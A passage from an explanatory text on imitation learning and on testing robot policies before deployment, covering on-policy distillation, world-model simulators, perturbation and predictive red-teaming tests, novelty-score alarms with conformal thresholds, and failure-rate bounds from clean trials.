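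*Physical AI* points out that such experience is expensive. Real attempts use time, equipment, energy and the work of people who supervise and reset the robot. A failure can break an object or leave the robot in a state from which it cannot continue its original plan. The survey calls for records that include the commands and their observed outcomes, along with ways for the robot to recover, stop safely or ask for help.

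### On-policy distillation

For language models, the counterpart of DAgger is *on-policy distillation*. A smaller model, the student, writes a response, and a stronger model, the teacher, gives its own probabilities for the next token at every point in the student's text. Training makes the student's probabilities more like the teacher's. A common loss is the KL divergence

$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{student}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\big),$$

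where $s_t$ is the prompt and the student's text so far.

Suppose the student has just made an arithmetic error. It assigns probability 0.9 to carrying on and 0.1 to checking the sum, while the teacher assigns 0.4 to carrying on and 0.6 to checking. The divergence at this point is 0.55 nats, and reducing it makes the student more likely to check. If the teacher never makes this error, the teacher's own text contains no example of how to respond to it.

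The teacher can comment on every token without tiring, and a bad passage wastes only computing time. Ross and colleagues tested the same idea earlier on a simpler sequence task, training a program to read handwritten words one letter at a time, using its previous guess as a clue to the next letter. Accuracy was 83.6 per cent when training always supplied the correct previous letter and 85.5 per cent with DAgger. The gain was modest, but the previous guess was only a small part of the input. A long answer from a language model depends much more on what the model has already written.

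The teacher's outputs are still predictions, and the student's mistakes may be unlike anything in the teacher's training data. If the teacher tends to continue a flawed argument in the same style, the student will learn to do the same, so it can match the teacher perfectly and still not recover from its own mistakes.

### Unreliable corrections

Human experts often correct the same mistake in different ways. If half of them steer 10 degrees left around an obstacle and the other half steer 10 degrees right, a policy that minimises squared error will steer straight into it. A policy that can represent both choices avoids this failure, but needs more data to learn them.

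Belkhale and colleagues show how such inconsistency can affect a whole run. Let $D_t$ be the average KL divergence between the learner's and the expert's action probabilities at step $t$, in the states the learner reaches. The divergence between the states that the two visit is then at most

$$\frac1H\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}(H-t)\,D_t.$$

With a horizon of 100, a disagreement on the first step counts 100 times as much as one on the last. In several human datasets, less consistent actions often went with worse policies. More varied states did not always help either, since they can spread a limited number of examples too thinly. A designer with a fixed budget therefore has to weigh each new recording from Edge against one from Centre.

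The expert may also not know the right action. A human driver who has always stayed in Centre may have no idea whether A or B leads back from Edge. If the driver guesses, the label is right half the time, and the learner is no better off. If the driver has a fixed but mistaken belief, asking again produces the same wrong label. Trying the suggested action once would show whether it is right, because the car would either return to Centre or go into the ditch. Many published tests avoid this problem by using a computer program as the expert. In the Mario experiment, for example, the expert could simulate the result of every action.

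## Testing a trained policy before deployment

The usual test in machine learning is to measure error on data held out of training. With expert-only data, the held-out runs come from the same expert as the training runs, so they too cover only states the expert visits. In the lane example, no held-out run contains Edge, so a clone that always plays A in Centre has zero held-out error whatever it would do at Edge.

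### Held-out error and real success

*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) compares policies' error on held-out demonstrations with their success on a real robot arm. The arm had to pick up a green ball from between two red ones and drop it in a basket. Cowling trained four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations, measured their errors on 25 held-out demonstrations and analysed 930 runs on the robot.

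Among models trained on 200 demonstrations, those with lower held-out error tended to do worse on the robot. The type with the lowest error, a diffusion policy, succeeded in 3 of 110 runs. This is partly because some policies output more steps at once, which raises their measured error, since errors grow further into the future. But SmolVLA and π0.5 output the same number of steps and had almost the same error (4.98 and 5.11). SmolVLA succeeded in 38 per cent of runs and π0.5 in 73 per cent.

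Nearly all of that difference came from runs in which the arm never moved. Across all training sizes, this happened in 47 per cent of SmolVLA's runs and 96 per cent of the diffusion policy's. A held-out demonstration cannot show this failure, because the demonstrator always moved the arm. The closest match is the pause before the demonstrator starts, and a policy that never moves gets those frames right. When Cowling cut the pauses from the training data, the diffusion policy's success rose from 2 in 40 runs to 34 in 70, while its held-out error rose slightly.

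Missing states are only part of the explanation. Untrimmed recordings can include the arm at rest, but the arm always moves eventually. The test room was also dimmer than the recording room. In brighter light, the same diffusion policies started in 16 of 50 runs instead of 2. The study covers one task on one arm, so the size of the effect may differ for other tasks or arms.

Held-out error is still useful. Among the runs in which SmolVLA started, lower error went with higher success, and an unusually high error can reveal a broken training run. But the developer has to measure the error of the actions themselves rather than the training loss. For the diffusion policy and SmolVLA, the training loss on held-out data rose two- to fivefold during training, even where the actions improved. Stopping at the lowest loss would have ended training a tenth of the way through.

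### Trial runs in simulators and world models

To learn how a policy behaves in the states it reaches itself, we need runs in which it chooses the actions. A simulator makes such runs easy and safe if its rules are right. For the clone that slips to B on 1 per cent of its steps in Centre, a simulator with the correct transition table would reproduce the 100-step totals of 99.0 in world 1 and 63.4 in world 2. But the table's row for A at Edge has to come from a source other than the expert's recordings.

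Many robotics researchers now use a *world model* instead, which is a network that predicts the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's action. The policy chooses an action from the generated images, and the model then generates the next ones. A world model trained on the same expert recordings as the policy lacks data on the same states. In the lane, every recorded step ends in Centre, so the simplest model that fits the data always predicts Centre and gives the slipping clone a total of 100 in both worlds.

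*PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) found a similar error in video models trained on human demonstrations, which often generated a success when the real robot failed. To correct this, the researchers let a robot play with objects, unsupervised for up to eight hours at a time, on tasks that another model proposed. They then compared a model trained on six hours of demonstrations with one trained on six hours of play. Image error was almost equal on successful runs (0.084 and 0.082), but the play model had less error on missed grasps (0.066 against 0.080). After training on 30 hours of play, the model predicted success rates for 18 policies that had a correlation of 0.88 with the real ones. Varied data alone did not ensure good predictions. A model trained on people playing freely with the objects gave the worst predictions, perhaps because people moved differently from the policies.

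*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) adapted a large video model to robotics and checked it against more than 1,600 real trials. The model ranked eight policies accurately. For one policy, it also predicted how much different changes to the scene would hurt performance, with unfamiliar objects to handle doing the most harm and distracting toys the least. However, the predicted success rates were lower than the real ones, the simulated runs lasted only eight seconds, and objects sometimes appeared in them from nowhere.

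The same researchers used the model to look for dangerous behaviour. In one simulated scene, the robot touched a person's hand while grabbing a block, and in another it closed a laptop without first removing a pair of scissors. The real robot repeated both mistakes when the researchers recreated the scenes with props.

An accurate ranking helps a developer choose between policies, and *GigaWorld-1* (2026) treats the correlation between predicted and real success as a key measure of a world model. But a decision to deploy also depends on the success rate itself, and the correlation would still be perfect if every prediction were 20 percentage points too high.

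*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven world models on 20 tasks for a two-armed robot, with a conventional simulator as the reference. Across five policies, the average correlation between predicted and reference success rates ranged from −0.31 for the worst model to 0.60 for the best. Repeating the simulator runs gave a correlation of 0.94. The paper also tested the models on 60 pairs of similar scenes, chosen because a policy's success rate changed sharply between them. The models understated the change in 400 of 420 comparisons. In one case, turning a bottle by 20 degrees cut a policy's success rate from 100 per cent to 0. Four models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 points.

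Models vary widely in how often they show false successes. *MiraBench* (2026) altered scenes so that the task should fail, then tested three models on about 30 clips each. The models showed a success in 60, 38 and 0 per cent of clips. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports a new model that cuts the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. The baseline model's errors were most obvious for policies that rarely succeed, because it showed completed tasks after failed grasps.

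*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and real success for six policies. In that test, the model received each policy's actions in advance, so the policies never had to react to generated images. High agreement can also depend on which policies the researchers test. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that visits new states or exploits an error in the model.

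A tester can sometimes tell which simulated runs to distrust. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a world model on most of a 427-hour dataset and found that its errors were concentrated in states and actions with little data. One warning sign was disagreement between predictions that started from different random noise. This sign could still be absent where there are no data at all. For example, the lane model that always predicts Centre would do so whatever noise it started from, so its predictions would never disagree.

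### Forcing the policy off the expert's path

Waiting for a policy to make a mistake can take a long time. If the clone slips once in 10,000 steps, a 100-step run has about a 1 per cent chance of visiting Edge. A tester can instead start the car at Edge and see whether it returns. The *recovery rate* is the share of such runs in which the policy gets back to its task. The clone always chooses A at Edge, so a single trial shows that its recovery rate is 100 per cent in world 1 or 0 in world 2.

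In a real task, the tester has to repeat the trial with disturbances of different sizes and directions. It also helps to measure how often the expert recovers from the same states, since some, such as Ditch, are impossible to recover from.

In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) simulated a knock to a robot's camera by raising it 10 centimetres partway through each run. The table gives success rates as percentages for a diffusion policy and a similar type called a flow policy.

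| Task | Flow policy, no knock | Flow policy, knock | Diffusion policy, no knock | Diffusion policy, knock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a can | 98 | 84 | 98 | 95 |
| Pass a hammer between two arms | 85 | 63 | 84 | 76 |
| Assemble a tool frame | 77 | 53 | 82 | 54 |

The same knock to the camera lowered the diffusion policy's success rate by 3 percentage points on one task and 28 on another, so a test on one task doesn't reliably predict the result on another. The camera stayed in its new position, so these results measure performance under a lasting change. Testing recovery would require disturbing the robot once and then leaving the scene alone.

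Some of these tests do not need a robot. To detect when a policy would fail to start the arm moving, Cowling proposes giving it the opening images of held-out demonstrations and checking whether its actions would move the arm within a second. Cowling has not yet tested whether this predicts real behaviour.

Perturbation tests cover only the disturbances the tester thinks of. They can also put the policy in states it would never reach after deployment, and a failure there may not matter.

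#### Predictive red teaming

Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, estimate the effect of a change in the scene before anyone sets it up.

1. Take images from the start of ordinary runs and use an image-editing model to add a change, such as red lighting or a person near the table. A second model rejects edits that do not match the instruction.
2. Give the edited images to the policy and measure how far its internal representation of each one is from those of ordinary training images.
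3. Set a threshold on this distance so that the share of ordinary images beyond it equals the policy's known failure rate.
4. Predict the success rate in the changed scene as one minus the share of edited images beyond the threshold.

For example, if a policy fails in 35 per cent of ordinary runs, the threshold is set to flag 35 per cent of ordinary images. If the same threshold flags 90 of 100 edited images, the predicted success rate is 10 per cent.

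The researchers compared the predictions with more than 500 real trials of two grasping policies under twelve changes. The average error was 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. Changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut one policy's success rate from about 65 per cent to 10, while a person standing close to the table made little difference. The method correctly predicted that table height would matter more. When the researchers added about 100 demonstrations from each of the three conditions with the worst predictions, the success rate in those conditions rose two- to sevenfold.

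The method cannot detect changes the camera does not show, such as a heavier object. It also uses only the first image of each run, so it does not test states the policy reaches later. Finally, it treats unfamiliarity as a sign of failure, so an edited image of the car at Edge would lead to the same prediction in both worlds of the lane.

### Novelty scores

A novelty score measures how much a state differs from those in the training data. It can be computed while the policy runs, both during tests and after deployment.

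One kind of score comes from a density model, which learns which observations are common. Xu and colleagues train a network $f$ to turn the expert's observations into random noise with a standard normal distribution. For a new observation $O$, they calculate

$$Z=O+f(O),\qquad \text{score}=\lVert Z\rVert^2.$$

A familiar observation should produce a $Z$ that resembles ordinary noise, while an unfamiliar one tends to produce a longer $Z$ and so a higher score.

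Disagreement between several networks can also serve as a score, but it has the weakness already seen in value networks and reward models, and it takes more computation than a single density model.

If the tester has recordings of the learner, a classifier can try to tell the learner's states from the expert's. With equal numbers of each, the highest possible accuracy is

$$\frac12\Big(1+\frac12\sum_s\big|d^{\pi}(s)-d^{E}(s)\big|\Big),$$

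where $d^{\pi}$ and $d^{E}$ are the learner's and the expert's visitation distributions. For the slipping clone, this is 50.5 per cent in world 1 and 68.3 per cent in world 2. The states that the classifier identifies as the learner's are good places to start recovery tests. An accuracy close to 50 per cent does not show that a policy is safe, however. With a slip rate of 0.1 per cent in world 2, the figure is only 52.4 per cent, although 9 per cent of runs end in the ditch.

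#### Novelty and danger

Novelty scores don't measure what happens after a policy reaches an unfamiliar state. Edge is equally novel in both worlds, but the clone recovers from it in only one. In the trials by Majumdar and colleagues, the person stood closer to the table than anyone in the training data, but the policy worked about as well as before.

A dangerous state can also look familiar. A road with invisible ice produces the same image as a dry one. Cowling's motionless arm is in the same position as at the start of a demonstration, so a score based on single images could miss the failure. Xu and colleagues also noticed that their score sometimes depended more on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, than on what the cameras showed.

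### Setting an alarm threshold

*Conformal calibration* uses successful runs to decide how high a novelty score must be to set off an alarm. In its simplest form, the tester records $N$ successful runs of the policy and notes the highest score in each. To limit false alarms to a share $\alpha$ of successful runs, the tester sets the threshold at the $k$-th smallest of these values, where

$$k=\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil.$$

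Suppose the next successful run takes place under the same conditions. Its highest score is then equally likely to have any rank among the $N+1$ runs, so the chance that it exceeds the threshold is at most

$$\frac{N+1-k}{N+1}\le\alpha.$$

With 99 runs and $\alpha=0.05$, the threshold is the 95th smallest value. At this setting, the method needs at least 19 successful runs.

Xu and colleagues use a threshold that changes during the run, because scores rise and fall as a task moves through its stages. They use some of the calibration runs to compute the average score at each moment, and the others to measure how far a successful run can stray from that average.

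The guarantee limits false alarms but does not ensure that the alarm detects any failures. Even an alarm that never sounded would satisfy it. The guarantee also no longer holds when conditions change.

When the alarm sounds also depends on which runs the tester uses to calibrate it. In world 1, 63 per cent of the slipping clone's 100-step runs visit Edge and recover. An alarm calibrated on the expert's runs would sound in all of these, even with $\alpha$ set to 5 per cent. An alarm calibrated on the clone's own successful runs stays silent at Edge in world 1 but sounds there in world 2, where no successful run includes Edge. To collect those successful runs in world 2, the tester has to let 63 per cent of trials end in the ditch. Once calibrated, the alarm leaves the tester a single step in which to intervene after it sounds at Edge.

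#### Detection rates and false alarms

Xu and colleagues tested nine scores on four simulated tasks and two tasks with a real two-armed robot, mostly with the conformal threshold and $\alpha$ at 5 per cent. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs without an alarm. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The best score for each case had an average balanced accuracy of about 76 per cent in simulation and 74 per cent on the robot. These averages somewhat overstate what a developer could expect, because a developer would have to choose a score before seeing the results.

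If 5 per cent of successful runs set off the alarm, a balanced accuracy of 76 per cent means that it detects 57 per cent of failures. If a policy fails in 2 per cent of its runs, 1,000 runs would produce about 60 alarms. Only 11 of those would be for failures, and the alarm would miss the other 9 failures.

Changed conditions made false alarms much more common. When the real robot was given a towel that was crumpled or a new colour, thresholds set using ordinary runs sometimes flagged nearly every successful run. Some of these alarms may have been reasonable, since many of the successful runs were slow or jerky. Recalibrating the threshold on successful runs from the new conditions helped, but someone has to carry out those runs first.

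Failures also have to be detected in time. One alternative method, which compares batches of 256 predicted action sequences, took 1.45 seconds per step, against about 0.04 seconds for the density score. In nearly all the simulated tests, this slower method detected failures, on average, only after a successful run would have finished.

### Counting failure-free trials

A series of trials without a failure puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If a policy fails in a share $p$ of runs and the runs are independent, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

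$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

| Successes in a row | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One failure in 300 runs raises the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure rate from 1.0 to about 1.6 per cent. If the developer then changes the policy, the count starts again from zero, because the earlier runs tested a different policy.

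Small tests give only a rough estimate of the success rate, even when the policy sometimes fails. Cowling estimates that a success rate measured over ten runs is uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way. That is roughly one standard error when half the runs succeed, so a 95 per cent interval would be about twice as wide.

The limit applies only to runs like those in the test. Three hundred runs from the same starting position on one calm afternoon are weak evidence about other positions or windy days. Suppose a clone that never slips completes 300 runs on a sheltered lane in world 2. The 1 per cent limit is correct for that lane, but on an exposed lane where gusts push the car to Edge in a fifth of runs, the clone's failure rate would be 20 per cent.

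If a share $w$ of the runs in use will take place under untested conditions, the tester has to allow for failure in all of them. The overall limit is then

$$(1-w)\,p_{\max}+w,$$

which is about 6 per cent for 300 clean runs and $w=0.05$. More trials under the old conditions cannot bring it below 5 per cent.

The failure rate also depends on the length of the runs. If failures are equally likely at every step, an upper limit of 1 per cent for 100-step runs becomes almost 10 per cent for 1,000-step runs.

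### An order for the checks

It makes sense to start with checks that are safe and take little effort. The table shows how they apply to the slipping clone, with a horizon of 100.

| Step | Result in world 1 | Result in world 2 | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Held-out expert error | 1% | 1% | Faulty training |
| 2. Coverage of the policy's actions | No data for B in Centre | No data for B in Centre | Untried actions in familiar states |
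| 3. Runs in an independent simulator | 99.0 out of 100 | 63.4 out of 100 | Compounding errors |
| 4. Forced starts at Edge | Always recovers | Never recovers | Missing recovery skills |
| 5. Supervised real runs | None end in the ditch | 63% end in the ditch | Errors in the simulator |
| 6. Alarm calibrated on successful runs | Silent at Edge | Sounds at Edge | Unusual states after deployment |

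A high error at step 1 is a reason to retrain the policy, while a low error only justifies moving on to step 2. The gap at step 2 means that a slip to B needs further testing, but it is not by itself a reason to refuse deployment.

At step 3, the loss of 36.6 in world 2 would justify refusing deployment. The good result in world 1 counts only if the simulator's rules for Edge come from somewhere other than the expert's recordings. If no such simulator exists, the tester has to rely on the later steps.

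Step 4 needs a closed track or a supervisor who can take over. If the car ends up in the ditch from a state it could plausibly reach, that is grounds for refusing to deploy the policy. The same is true if there is no safe way to test such a state, unless a backup system would take control there.

At step 5, the operator should not deploy the policy until the upper limit on its failure rate, under the conditions in which the car will drive, is below what the operator can accept. The policy in world 2 would fail this test quickly, since its chance of five clean runs in a row is less than 1 per cent. Step 6 supports unsupervised driving only if something can respond to the alarm in time, which in world 2 means within one step.

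After a refusal in world 2, the developer could add the correct label for Edge and retrain the policy. The developer would then have to repeat all the checks, because the new policy might visit different states.

A clone that never slips is harder to judge. It gets the same results in both worlds at every step except the forced start at Edge, where it recovers in world 1 and goes into the ditch in world 2. Whether that failure justifies refusing deployment depends on how often wind or another disturbance would push the car to Edge.
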